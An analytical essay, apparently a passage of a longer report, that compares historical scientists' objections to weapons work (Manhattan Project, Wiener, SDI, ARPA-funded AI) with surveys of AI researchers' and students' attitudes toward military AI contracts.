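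The equivalent study in AI would compare pay for similar jobs with and without military work. If the premium for military work shrank over the years, that might mean objections were fading. But military jobs can also pay more because they require security clearance or secrecy. Finding no premium would also prove little, because an employer that needs 50 engineers and can find 200 who don't mind the work has no reason to pay extra, even if another 800 would refuse at any price.

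Job moves could show whether people act on their objections. Suppose the share of staff leaving each year rises from 10% to 14% at a company that signs a military contract, and from 10% to 12% at a similar company that does not. The contract would be a plausible cause of the extra two percentage points. Knowing where people went would help, because someone who leaves Google for another Pentagon supplier probably did not leave over Pentagon work. Investigators would also have to count the people who joined because of the defence work. The hardest part would be finding a comparable company without such a contract.

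Comparing companies that received the same demand would test whether competition leaves them any choice. Fortune reported that in 2026 OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all accepted Pentagon terms similar to Google's, while Anthropic refused. This refusal shows that yielding was not inevitable for every company. It is harder to explain why Anthropic refused when the others accepted, because there are so few cases and the companies also differ in size, ownership and dependence on government. Records made before the demand would help most, such as staff surveys and executives' notes on which uses they would refuse and what they expected to lose by refusing.

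## How earlier scientists acted: the atomic bomb, missile defence and military funding of AI

Historians of earlier weapons programmes have scientists' private letters, petitions and a secret ballot, while outsiders judging an AI company today have mostly public statements. Historians can also check what the scientists did once the danger that had brought them into the work was gone. If that danger was really their reason for doing the work, many of them should have stopped.

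### After the German threat

The Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs, attracted many scientists who feared that Hitler would get one first. In June 1945 seven members of its Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago wrote in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) that this fear was "the main motivation" for what American scientists had started. One of the seven, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, later recalled in an interview a terrifying period when "we thought we were losing the race with Adolf Hitler".

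Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came from Britain to the atomic bomb project's Los Alamos laboratory in early 1944 to help prevent a Nazi victory. Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account* that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that March that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. Late in the year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

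Even Rotblat kept working on the bomb for most of a year after he first suspected it was unnecessary. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he said he realised soon after arriving that his fear of a German bomb was unfounded, because the Americans were taking so long even with their enormous resources. *Joseph Rotblat*, a biographical article, quotes him explaining that he stayed, unhappily, because the Germans might have found a shortcut.

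Before Rotblat left Los Alamos, security officers compiled a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with atomic secrets. He could easily disprove the details, but the head of intelligence forbade him to tell anyone why he was going. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat*, a US government history, calls him the only wartime Los Alamos scientist to leave for moral reasons.

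Rotblat later described the reasons colleagues gave him for staying. Most often, they were curious whether the calculations were right and wanted to see the test before debating the bomb's use. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A third group agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all these people scientists with a social conscience, but he thought they were a minority and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

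He wrote this some forty years later, and the ban had kept him from discussing his decision with colleagues at the time. Edward Teller, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave his reasons in July 1945, before anyone had used the bomb and just after he had declined to help with a petition against using it on Japan. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945), he wrote that he had worked on the project "because the problems interested me". He added that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work but could not get him into it. If curiosity drew Teller in, pressure is unlikely to have overridden a pro-social motive in his case.

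Teller did have moral arguments, however. He thought that using the bomb in combat might help convince people that another war would be fatal, and that scientists had no special right to decide how it was used. People's memories of their motives can change even when they wrote them down, and Teller's later account differs from the letter. In *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (1962), he said J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, had talked him out of circulating the petition.

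Oppenheimer was wary of the motives scientists gave for building the bomb. In a speech at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, which the laboratory published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023), he said that his colleagues had spoken of fear of the enemy, curiosity, adventure, and a belief that the world should know what was possible. Some had also argued that atomic weapons were least likely to lead to disaster if the United States developed them. Oppenheimer thought he had given all of these reasons himself at one time or another. But he said the underlying reason was that the work was "an organic necessity", because a scientist cannot stop such a thing and believes it is good to give humanity more power over the world.

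This motive is pro-social in a sense, but it would justify almost any research for almost any customer. It also doesn't explain why Rotblat, who was a scientist too, stopped.

Some scientists seem to have stopped thinking about their original motive. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) recounts that Richard Feynman, asked late in life about his part in the project, replied that in the race against the clock he forgot to think about why he had joined. He had an absorbing problem and a deadline, so nobody needed to bribe or threaten him. He was also very junior at the time, and recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that "I worried about no big decisions."

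The scientists' behaviour after the war supports the view that motives persist. Once secrecy and the wartime deadline had eased, many of them campaigned for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in 1946. At least some of those who had postponed the moral debate until after the war had meant to return to it.

New pressure could still bring scientists back to weapons work. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, publicly opposed developing the hydrogen bomb in early 1950. He went to work on it after the Korean War began that June, though his opinion of the weapon had changed much less than his conduct. He later explained that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't, and that he might do more for disarmament from inside.

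### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Scientists in Chicago objected more than those at Los Alamos, although both groups worked on the same project under the same wartime secrecy. Byers notes that the Chicago scientists had largely solved their main problems by then, while those at Los Alamos were hurrying to assemble the bombs. Time to think may therefore have mattered as much as conscience. But Chicago also had Franck and Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who was exceptionally persistent, so workload cannot explain the whole difference.

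Franck and colleagues proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of other nations. They argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement and start an arms race by the next morning. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

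They argued from national advantage as well as humanitarian concern. If no agreement was possible, they wrote, America should delay revealing the bomb so that it could build a larger stockpile before its rivals started. They offered this as a reason "quite independently of any humanitarian considerations". They probably both cared about national advantage and chose arguments that would persuade a Secretary of War.

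Their advice came late, because a committee advising the Secretary of War had already agreed on 1 June, ten days before the date on the report, to recommend using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Four senior project scientists, including Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, then considered the alternatives. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945), they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They gave this military advice while disclaiming any special competence in political and military problems.

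Szilard tried a petition next. His draft of 3 July, which survives as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war, and 59 people signed it. To win more support, he rewrote it to allow their use if Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused them. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), carries 70 signatures, including his own. It is dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test, by which time the army no longer needed most of the signatories.

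Szilard knew that his petition would probably fail. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, he told colleagues that it mattered to put their moral opposition on record "however small the chance" of influencing events. He pointed out that many of them blamed ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, even though Germans who protested risked their lives and liberty. He added that the scientists would risk only the displeasure of their superiors by protesting.

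Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later lists in the same government file that sorted the signatories into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left the project. He concludes that officials probably used the lists to retaliate. The lists don't prove that anyone lost a job for signing, since many wartime jobs were ending anyway. Of the 70 signatories, 20 were junior chemists, junior physicists or research assistants, so people without secure reputations signed too.

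Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's page on the *Szilard Petition*. It therefore had no effect on the decision, but that doesn't show how strongly the signatories felt. A missing signature is an equally poor guide to a scientist's feelings. Of the seven people who wrote the Franck Report, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed the petition, but the other five had already objected in writing.

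### Norbert Wiener's refusal

The mathematician Norbert Wiener willingly worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war, but the atomic bombings changed what he was prepared to do. When a scientist at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to use in a guided missile project, Wiener refused and published his reply in the *Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947.

In *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), Norbert Wiener argued that guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would not protect Americans. He believed that sharing information about a weapon made its use practically certain, so he did not expect to publish future work that "may do damage in the hands of irresponsible militarists". He admitted that his refusal to give a company his paper was a formality in this instance, because the company could get it from the government with enough effort,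 but he welcomed the chance to raise the issue in public.

Wiener lost research money and access because of his refusal. According to Freeman Dyson (The New York Review of Books), he decided to have nothing more to do with government or industry, while his friend John von Neumann built a computer with government funding. The two saw little of each other afterwards. But Wiener kept his professorship at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became a best-selling author and later received the National Medal of Science (Brink, 2023, *Norbert Wiener*). His most painful professional loss was the end of his collaboration with the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch in 1951, which followed a false accusation within his family and was unrelated to the letter.

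Wiener refused to help the military for the rest of his life, which is good evidence that he was sincere, though tenure made refusing easier. His example is weak evidence that refusal works, because he could not control where his colleagues and methods went. He had recommended his wartime collaborator, Julian Bigelow, as chief engineer for von Neumann's computer, which physicists later used for hydrogen bomb calculations.

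### The boycott of missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme to develop a shield against Soviet nuclear missiles. Two years later physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. Signatories declared that a shield reliable enough to protect the American population was not technically feasible and that the programme would escalate the arms race. They also feared it would bring secrecy onto campuses.

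By May 1986 the organisers had about 6,500 signatures, about 3,700 of them from professors and senior researchers. The signatories included 57% of the combined faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments.

The programme still found enough willing scientists, even though more than half of the physicists in the leading departments refused to take part. James Ionson, who ran its office for university research, reported far more proposals than he could fund. The programme may have lost some of the best scientists, but much of its money went to defence companies and government laboratories anyway.

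The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI over the following decade and never built the shield Reagan had described. Technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War explain that better than the boycott does. The pledge probably had more effect on politics, by making it harder for the administration to claim that scientists supported the programme. Congress repeatedly gave SDI less money than Reagan requested, but it is impossible to say how much the pledge contributed to that.

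Most signatories gave up little funding by refusing SDI money. They could apply to other federal agencies, and the pledge did not prevent them from taking other military grants. Some worked in fields that SDI would never have funded. The boycott is therefore evidence that thousands of scientists would give up some money for a principle, but we can't tell from it what they would have done if SDI had been their only source of funding.

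The computer scientist David Parnas gave up more when he resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day. He had concluded that nobody could make the shield's software trustworthy. Parnas had worked for the US Navy for years and did not object to defence research, so his record fits the view that such work can itself be pro-social. In *SDI: A Violation of Professional Responsibility* (1987), he described colleagues who shared his technical doubts but took the money. They told him that the government would spend it regardless and that they could at least put it to good use. This is one of the clearest examples of self-justification in this history, though the account comes from Parnas, who was arguing against them.

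### AI and the Pentagon's research agency

Physicists could turn down SDI because they had other sources of funding, but early AI researchers had few. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, opened a computing office in 1962 and soon became the main funder of AI in the United States. For most of the 1960s it gave large grants to a few groups, chiefly at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon, and let them choose many of their own research problems.

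This freedom shrank after 1969, when Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without a direct relationship to a specific military function. Researchers who wanted to continue the same projects had to explain why the military would need them.

Philip Agre earned his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in the 1980s. In *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he recalled that researchers pursued questions for civilian or purely intellectual reasons and learned to describe them in terms that suited military funders. The vocabulary of AI made this easy. "Planning", for instance, could mean working out how a robot should stack blocks or how an army should move its supplies.

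The researchers' interests evidently survived Pentagon funding, but the Pentagon could also use their work for the military purposes named in their proposals. In 1991 the US military used DART, an AI planning program, to organise transport for the Gulf War, and DARPA later claimed that this alone had repaid its 30 years of investment in AI. Scientists who wrote "logistics" in a proposal to satisfy a funder may have accurately described the eventual use of their work without realising it.

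Agre's account also suggests why so few people objected. He had absorbed the field's technical way of thinking so thoroughly that at first he could not read serious work in non-technical disciplines. Researchers trained this way may have no moral doubts to suppress, because they lack practice in forming them. The motive that survived among Agre's colleagues was mostly curiosity rather than a pro-social one.

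Joseph Weizenbaum, who worked at the same university, did object. He was a refugee from Nazi Germany who had become famous for ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he asked what research on speech recognition was for. He noted that the Navy hoped to control ships by voice, and that machines that understood speech would make it much easier to monitor conversations. He thought scientists should be prepared to leave some research undone.

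John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and ran Stanford's ARPA-funded laboratory, called Weizenbaum's book "moralistic and incoherent". Weizenbaum had tenure and kept his post, but he did not persuade the leaders of his field to give up military money.

In October 1983 DARPA announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, for which it sought about $600 million over five years. The initiative was partly a response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a civilian programme to build intelligent computers. DARPA tied the research to three military goals: a self-driving vehicle, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. AI researchers who took the money after this almost certainly knew its military purpose.

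Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which began in 1981 as an email list at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, led the opposition. Its founders included Severo Ornstein, an engineer who had helped build the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, with ARPA funding. In *Strategic Computing: An Assessment*, Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman argued that nobody could test such systems under real wartime conditions. They warned that DARPA was encouraging false confidence in machines that would have to act in situations their designers had not foreseen.

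The initiative went ahead and cost about $1 billion over a decade, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA cut back its AI work in the late 1980s mainly because the results disappointed its managers. Suchman's opposition outlasted the programme, and forty years later she co-wrote *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, the study of Pentagon funding calls. Her motive survived, though one career proves little about a profession. It helped that she worked for Xerox in the 1980s and so did not depend on DARPA for a living.

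### What today's AI researchers have in common with them

| Case | Threat | Secrecy | Other funding | Ease of refusing or leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A German bomb, then a long war with Japan | Extreme | Little in wartime physics | Possible, but under suspicion |
| Wiener, 1947 | Possible future war | Low, since he avoided secret work | A university salary | Easy with tenure |
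| SDI boycott | Soviet missiles | Low on campus, though scientists feared more | Other federal grants | Easy, by not applying |
| ARPA-funded AI | Soviet power, later Japanese competition | Mostly low | Scarce at first, better by the 1980s | Hard for anyone whose laboratory depended on ARPA |
| AI companies in 2026 | Chinese military AI | High for commercial and classified work | Plentiful from customers and investors | Legal and common, but costly in pay and shares |

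Open dissent was most common where scientists had other funding and could refuse without leaving their jobs. The severity of the threat seems to have mattered less. Physicists in the 1980s faced thousands of Soviet warheads and still boycotted SDI, partly because they thought it would not work. At Los Alamos, most people stayed after the threat that had led them to join disappeared. Five cases are too few to separate these influences properly, especially since people who expected to object may have avoided the work. Isidor Rabi, for example, turned down the post of associate director at Los Alamos, partly because he thought radar mattered more to the war.

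AI researchers now have much of the physicists' freedom. They aren't confined to a guarded wartime site, and they can find well-paid work elsewhere. Businesses provide most of the money for AI, so a leading laboratory depends far less on the Pentagon than MIT's did in 1965, although defence grants still matter at universities.

However, AI engineers cannot refuse military work as easily as the physicists who boycotted SDI, who could decline one grant and go on with the same research. Large AI models are dual use, so an engineer who wants to refuse the military work has to leave the civilian work too, or persuade the company to turn the military work down. In this respect a commercial AI laboratory is more like Los Alamos, where the scientists built the bomb and others decided what to do with it.

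The Franck Report also shows the danger of objecting late. Chicago's scientists had the most bargaining power while the project still needed their discoveries, but they feared Germany then and had little reason to use that power. By the time they objected, the army had nearly everything it needed from them. AI researchers may have an advantage here, because companies keep needing people who can build new models.

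### The people history forgets

A history told through Rotblat, Szilard, Wiener and Weizenbaum makes acting on conscience look more common than it was, because writers remember the person who left and seldom write about the hundreds who stayed. Wiener's contemporaries disagreed about how typical he was. The editor of the *Atlantic Monthly* introduced his letter as representative of many American scientists. In *Pure Science*, an article in a socialist newspaper, Fenwick (1947) called Wiener's refusal honourable but thought most scientists were content to enjoy public esteem and unexpected pay rises. Neither gave figures.

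The objection is strong, and it rules out using famous dissenters to estimate how many scientists had pro-social motives. But scientists who objected silently are missing from the record too. If Rotblat had kept to his official story, historians would believe he left Los Alamos because of his wife. Others may have left for reasons like his and never said so.

The best remedy is a count that includes the people who did nothing memorable. Farrington Daniels, a senior chemist at the Chicago laboratory, organised one in July 1945 at the request of Arthur Compton, who oversaw its work. Section chiefs showed the question to members of their groups, who each put the number of their preferred option in an envelope. The 150 votes came from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections polled. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported these results:

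| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective militarily | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but make no military use of it | 16 | 11% |
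| Keep the bomb as secret as possible and do not use it in the war | 3 | 2% |

Only 13% of those polled wanted to rule out military use in the war altogether, but 85% rejected simply using the bomb to the greatest military effect. The most popular choice was ambiguous, since a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean bombing a Japanese target. Most of these people never signed Szilard's petition, so they would seem compliant from the public record, but in private they wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before the bomb's full use. Nobody held such a ballot at Los Alamos, so Rotblat's belief that most of his fellow scientists had no moral scruples rests on his own impression.

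## What AI researchers say in surveys and how they choose jobs

Surveys of AI researchers have had far lower response rates than the ballot that Farrington Daniels organised in Chicago. In autumn 2019, 17% of the researchers who received one survey replied, and in spring 2020 only 4% replied to another. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the leading AI laboratories' agreements with the Pentagon. A smaller study published in 2026 covers computer science students who were looking for jobs.

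### Opposition to autonomous weapons in 2019

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues reported the 2019 survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). They contacted 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 replied. About 80% of respondents worked in academia, compared with 68% of a sample of non-respondents. Respondents' publications were also less influential on average, so the survey probably under-represents the famous scientists who have the most bargaining power.

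Zhang and colleagues asked people whether they supported or opposed "researchers in" the country where they worked developing AI for that country's armed forces or intelligence agencies. Each person was asked about two of three uses, selected at random. The question covered all of the country's researchers, not specifically the respondent's own colleagues. Lethal autonomous weapons were strongly opposed by 58%, surveillance tools by 20% and military logistics by 6%. On a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support), the averages were −1.3, −0.3 and 0.5. Only about one person in seven opposed the logistics work, strongly or otherwise, so most respondents were presumably not pacifists.

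The survey by Zhang and colleagues defined lethal autonomous weapons as systems that, once a person switches them on, can pick targets and shoot without further human help. That definition covers automatic missile defences, which the 2018 pledge exempted. Opposition might have been even higher if the definition had excluded these defences.

The survey's best-known figure is that 31% would "resign or threaten to resign" over autonomous weapons. Only people who had said they opposed a use were asked what they would do if their own organisation had decided to research it for the military or an intelligence agency. They could tick as many actions as they liked, and "Resign or threaten to resign from your job" was a single option. For autonomous weapons, 42% of opponents ticked it, which is 31% of everyone asked about that use. The table gives the answers from the appendix by Zhang and colleagues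 as shares of everyone asked about each use.

| Action | Autonomous weapons | Surveillance | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid working on the project | 54.8% | 29.4% | 10.3% |
| Express concern to a superior | 50.9% | 28.7% | 8.9% |
| Sign a petition | 45.0% | 24.6% | 7.5% |
| Resign or threaten to resign | 30.9% | 10.7% | 2.5% |
| Join a public protest | 29.2% | 13.5% | 3.2% |
| Speak out publicly | 25.3% | 14.2% | 3.2% |

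The survey combined resigning with threatening to resign, so it doesn't show how many respondents were prepared to leave. A threat is a much smaller commitment, because the person who makes it loses little if the manager gives way and can still back down. For autonomous weapons, more people chose the combined option than chose speaking out publicly, although losing a job would usually harm them more. Some of them may have been thinking of a private threat.

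Respondents also distrusted the armed forces. On a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal), those who did research in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at 0.73 on average. The American public's average in a 2018 survey was 1.56. When Zhang and colleagues asked about Google's decision not to renew its Project Maven contract, 59% supported it and 9% opposed it.

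Few of these researchers seem to have been worried about an arms race. They rated how important it was to manage 13 problems that AI might cause, and put the risks of competition between the United States and China last, at 1.77 out of 3. The American public rated these risks 2.52. Zhang and colleagues warn that their wording may partly explain the researchers' low rating, since a person can think the risks are real but doubt that companies and governments can do much about them.

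In the follow-up question, respondents imagined an organisation that had decided to research a weapon, which is no longer the usual situation. By 2026, the typical dispute was about a company selling a general-purpose model to the Pentagon under an "all lawful uses" clause, without anyone at the company deciding to build a weapon. A researcher who would have resigned in the first case might accept the second, or might see no moral difference between them. The war in Ukraine may also have changed people's opinions about weapons. The 58% is therefore good evidence of what conference authors thought in 2019, but a poor estimate of what they think now.

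### Researchers in China and Europe

The 2019 survey contains very little evidence about researchers in China. The question about trust in the Chinese military was shown only to people who did research in China or the United States, and 60 of the 66 who answered it were in the United States. Their answers varied somewhat with where they had studied. The 16 people with first degrees from Chinese universities gave the Chinese military an average trust score of 1.01, compared with 0.27 from the 24 with American degrees. People with American degrees gave the US military 0.92, compared with 0.56 from those with Chinese degrees, but these averages come from only 17 and 15 people.

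Both groups may therefore trust the military of the country where they studied more than the rival country's. If so, researchers in Beijing and San Francisco who want to benefit people in general could reach different conclusions about defence work. But the answers of six people doing research in China don't show how staff at a Chinese laboratory would respond to a request from the army, and such staff might have good reason not to answer a survey frankly.

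Europe is better represented, since a third of the respondents worked there. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reports that opposition followed broadly the same pattern whether people had taken their first degree in Europe, North America or Asia. The survey dates from 2019, so it cannot show whether Europeans have since reconsidered their views on defence. The war in Ukraine has probably given them more reason than most to do so.

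### What American engineers thought of Pentagon work

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Between March and May 2020, the researchers emailed about 4,000 people who listed AI skills on LinkedIn and worked for AI companies in six American metropolitan areas.

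Only 160 people replied, 4% of those invited. Aiken and colleagues tried leaving defence and security out of the invitation, but this made no discernible difference to the response rate. This suggests that the subject did not put many people off, though those who did not reply may still have had different opinions from those who did.

Of the 140 people who answered the main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project with Pentagon funding, nearly 40% were neutral and less than a quarter were negative. Even if the respondents were a random sample, the 38% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The survey is still useful evidence that AI engineers as a group did not refuse to work with the Pentagon, as newspapers often suggested they did after the Maven protests.

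Aiken and colleagues asked about reasons in two ways and got different answers. When people wrote down the most convincing reason to do such work, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for their country, and 40% mentioned research and funding. When they chose from a list of benefits, they most often picked interesting problems. The researchers suggest that the list may have left out some ways of doing good, or that people may think of doing good first but find other benefits more compelling when reminded of them.

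If the second explanation is right, the motive many AI engineers state depends partly on how they are asked. Teller also put curiosity before moral arguments in his 1945 letter. A reason a person finds convincing may not be the one that would lead them to take the job.

The reasons against were more varied. When people gave reasons in their own words, 59% named concern about causing harm, ranging from general unease to specific objections to surveillance or autonomous weapons. Discomfort with how the Pentagon might use the work was also the most common reason people chose from a list. Many others disliked the paperwork, security clearances or limits on publishing.

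Rivalry between states seems to have affected mainly people who were already willing. Of those who felt positive about Pentagon work, 40% said that a greater threat from foreign adversaries would make them more willing to do it. Only 9% of those who felt negative (three of 33) said the same, but 45% of them said that an offer of non-combat work would make them more willing.

### The scenario experiment

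Aiken and colleagues also randomly assigned people to read about one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts that their company was considering. Two were for predicting extreme weather for disaster relief, and two were for giving soldiers augmented-reality headsets, which overlay information on what the wearer sees. In each pair, one project was part of an American effort and the other involved allies. The fifth contract was for the Pentagon's own office work.

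Overall, 64% of people were willing to work on the contract they read about. The share was 86% for the American disaster-relief project (18 of 21 people) and 42% for the American battlefield headset project (8 of 19). Adding allies made no significant difference. The groups were very small, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between the disaster-relief and headset projects. Differences between the people are also unlikely to explain it, because they were assigned at random.

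The most common response to a contract for battlefield headsets was to avoid working on it. Hardly anyone considered resigning, threatening to resign, or protesting or speaking out in public. By comparison, 31% of conference authors had chosen the resignation option for autonomous weapons, a much more serious case than headsets.

That difference is a serious objection to using the CSET survey in debates about autonomous weapons. The survey measured attitudes to Pentagon work in general, and the only battlefield technology in its experiment left the soldier in control. Someone could welcome Pentagon projects, as 38% did in the CSET survey, and still strongly oppose autonomous weapons, as 58% did in the other. The two surveys therefore don't contradict each other, and the CSET results don't support a claim that American engineers would accept such weapons.

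Most respondents in both surveys distinguished between uses, which fits the view that defence work can be pro-social better than it fits a simple conflict between conscience and the army. But almost all of them were judging contracts that somebody else would sign, so the surveys also fit the view that pro-social motives persist as long as researchers lack power.

### Does familiarity change minds, or do the willing choose the work?

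In the CSET survey, people who said they had worked for an employer with Pentagon funding were more positive about such work than people who had not. Those who had worked directly on a funded project were especially positive. One possible explanation is that engineers stop worrying after they meet thoughtful officers and learn that most military software is mundane. A less flattering one is that they find ways to justify the work, as Bandura's theory would predict.

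The other possible explanation is that people who already view the work positively are more likely to choose it. Suppose a company has 100 engineers, of whom 38 are positive about a Pentagon project, 40 are neutral and 22 are negative. If 20 of the positive engineers and 10 of the neutral ones volunteer, two-thirds of the engineers with Pentagon experience will be positive, even though nobody has changed their mind.

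Aiken and colleagues checked federal contracting records and report in an endnote that people whose current employer had held a Pentagon contract since 2015 were no more positive than anyone else. Neither reading holds at the level of whole companies. If objectors had avoided such companies in large numbers, or if merely working at one made people more comfortable with the Pentagon, the staff there should have been more favourable.

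Aiken and colleagues think this is because many people did not know about their employer's contracts or had nothing to do with them. That is plausible, since only 17% of respondents said they always knew who funded their projects. However, people who like the armed forces may also be more likely to notice a military contract and remember it years later, which could account for part of the link.

There is some direct evidence that people chose work that fit their views. When Aiken and colleagues asked whether concerns about the Pentagon had ever affected respondents' careers, some said the concerns had influenced where they worked or which projects they took. Schneider and colleagues found similar sorting in their experiments on immoral work. The Aiken survey has no such evidence that anyone's opinion changed, because it questioned each person only once. It is therefore better supported that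 willing people chose the work, though familiarity with it may also have changed some minds.

### Students looking for their first job

In *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis*, Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) studied people who were about to make this choice. They recruited 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States through university departments, professors and Reddit forums. Nobody can know how many people saw the invitation, so there is no meaningful response rate. Ninety participants, 61 in Canada and 29 in the United States, were in their final year or had just graduated. Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to represent computer science students in general, and only some of these students will ever work on AI.

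The students ranked what mattered to them in a job from 1 (most important) to 7 (least important). Pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last of the six named considerations, at 5.01. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

Ethics may influence job choices even when students rank it low. A student might refuse on ethical grounds to consider arms manufacturers, then choose among all other employers mainly by pay. That student would look indifferent to ethics in the ranking.

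Abdalla and colleagues then asked about military use of the students' labour. The four possible answers specified what each level of concern would mean in practice. These are the results for the 80 final-year students and recent graduates who replied:

| Answer | What the student would refuse | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No concern | Nothing | 47.5% |
| Slight concern | Teams that directly supply military contracts | 22.5% |
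| Concern | Teams that may supply them indirectly | 17.5% |
| Strong concern | Any company that supplies them at all | 12.5% |

Among the men, 58% had no concern, compared with 30% of everyone else. The students also picked the answer they thought best described most graduates looking for jobs. Only 17% thought most graduates had a concern or a strong concern, while 30% gave one of those answers for themselves. Abdalla and colleagues conclude that students underestimate how much others care.

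This comparison is weak evidence that students misjudge each other. If 30% of graduates have one of the stronger concerns, most don't, and a student who said so was right. To show a misjudgment, the researchers would have had to ask students what percentage of graduates shared each view.

### How far the students' choices contradicted their beliefs

Some students were at least slightly concerned about military contracts but had applied to a company that had them. The survey showed these students examples of such contracts, such as providing cloud services for the US military. It did the same for four other issues, including privacy and environmental damage. Across all five issues, only 55% of these students said they were now less likely to apply. Many of the others clearly thought something was wrong but were willing to work there anyway.

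For military work, however, the gap between belief and decision is smaller than this figure suggests. Students who chose "slight concern" or "concern" had said they would still apply to other teams at the same company, so applying to work on YouTube at Google would not contradict their answer. Only the 10 students with a strong concern had ruled out such companies.

Ignorance explains some of the rest. Abdalla and colleagues report that, among 12 of the final-year students and recent graduates, six knew nothing about the military work of companies they had applied to, three knew about part of it and three knew about all of it. The six who knew nothing had not knowingly acted against their beliefs. Twelve people are too few to estimate how often students knowingly do so.

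The students' reasons are more informative than the percentages. Some wrote about money and the shortage of jobs, and one said they would accept an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Others argued that somebody else would take the job, that managers or lawmakers were responsible, or that every large company did something objectionable. About a fifth of the students who said the examples wouldn't change their minds wrote that the companies' prestige and pay outweighed their ethical concerns.

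Students who worried about military work mostly said it depended on what their own team would do. One said a company that directly developed arms would be a different matter. This could be a considered moral position or a first small step toward lower standards, and a short written answer cannot show which. A few students saw no conflict because they thought defence work was good. One wrote that it would be "an honor to serve my country".

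This is some of the best evidence that pressure can weaken the influence of good intentions, but the students were worried about rent and a poor job market, not military demands or competition with a foreign rival. AI specialists with several job offers have less need for such excuses.

Abdalla and colleagues note that military work ranked among the students' weakest concerns, while an earlier study, *It's about power* (2023), found it at least as prominent as privacy or surveillance among employed software engineers. This difference is also surprising, because one would expect engineers to be less concerned than students if working in the industry simply made people less scrupulous. The studies used different methods and recruited different people, so the contrast is only suggestive. Perhaps students have not yet had to think about the subject. Abdalla and colleagues cite a 2020 review of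 ethics syllabuses, none of which covered military uses of technology.

### What stated intentions can predict

Psychologists have compared what people say they will do with what they later do. In a 2002 review, Paschal Sheeran found that intentions accounted for 28% of the variation in behaviour. In the studies he could break down, typically about half of the people who intended to act did so, and people who did not intend to act very rarely did. Most of this research concerned health behaviour, such as exercising or attending a medical screening, where acting on an intention was unlikely to mean losing a salary.

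The link between intention and action is weaker in research on jobs. In 2000, Rodger Griffeth, Peter Hom and Stefan Gaertner combined many studies of staff turnover and found a correlation of 0.38 between intending to quit and quitting. Intentions therefore accounted for about 14% (0.38 squared) of the variation in who left, though they were still one of the best predictors in the analysis.

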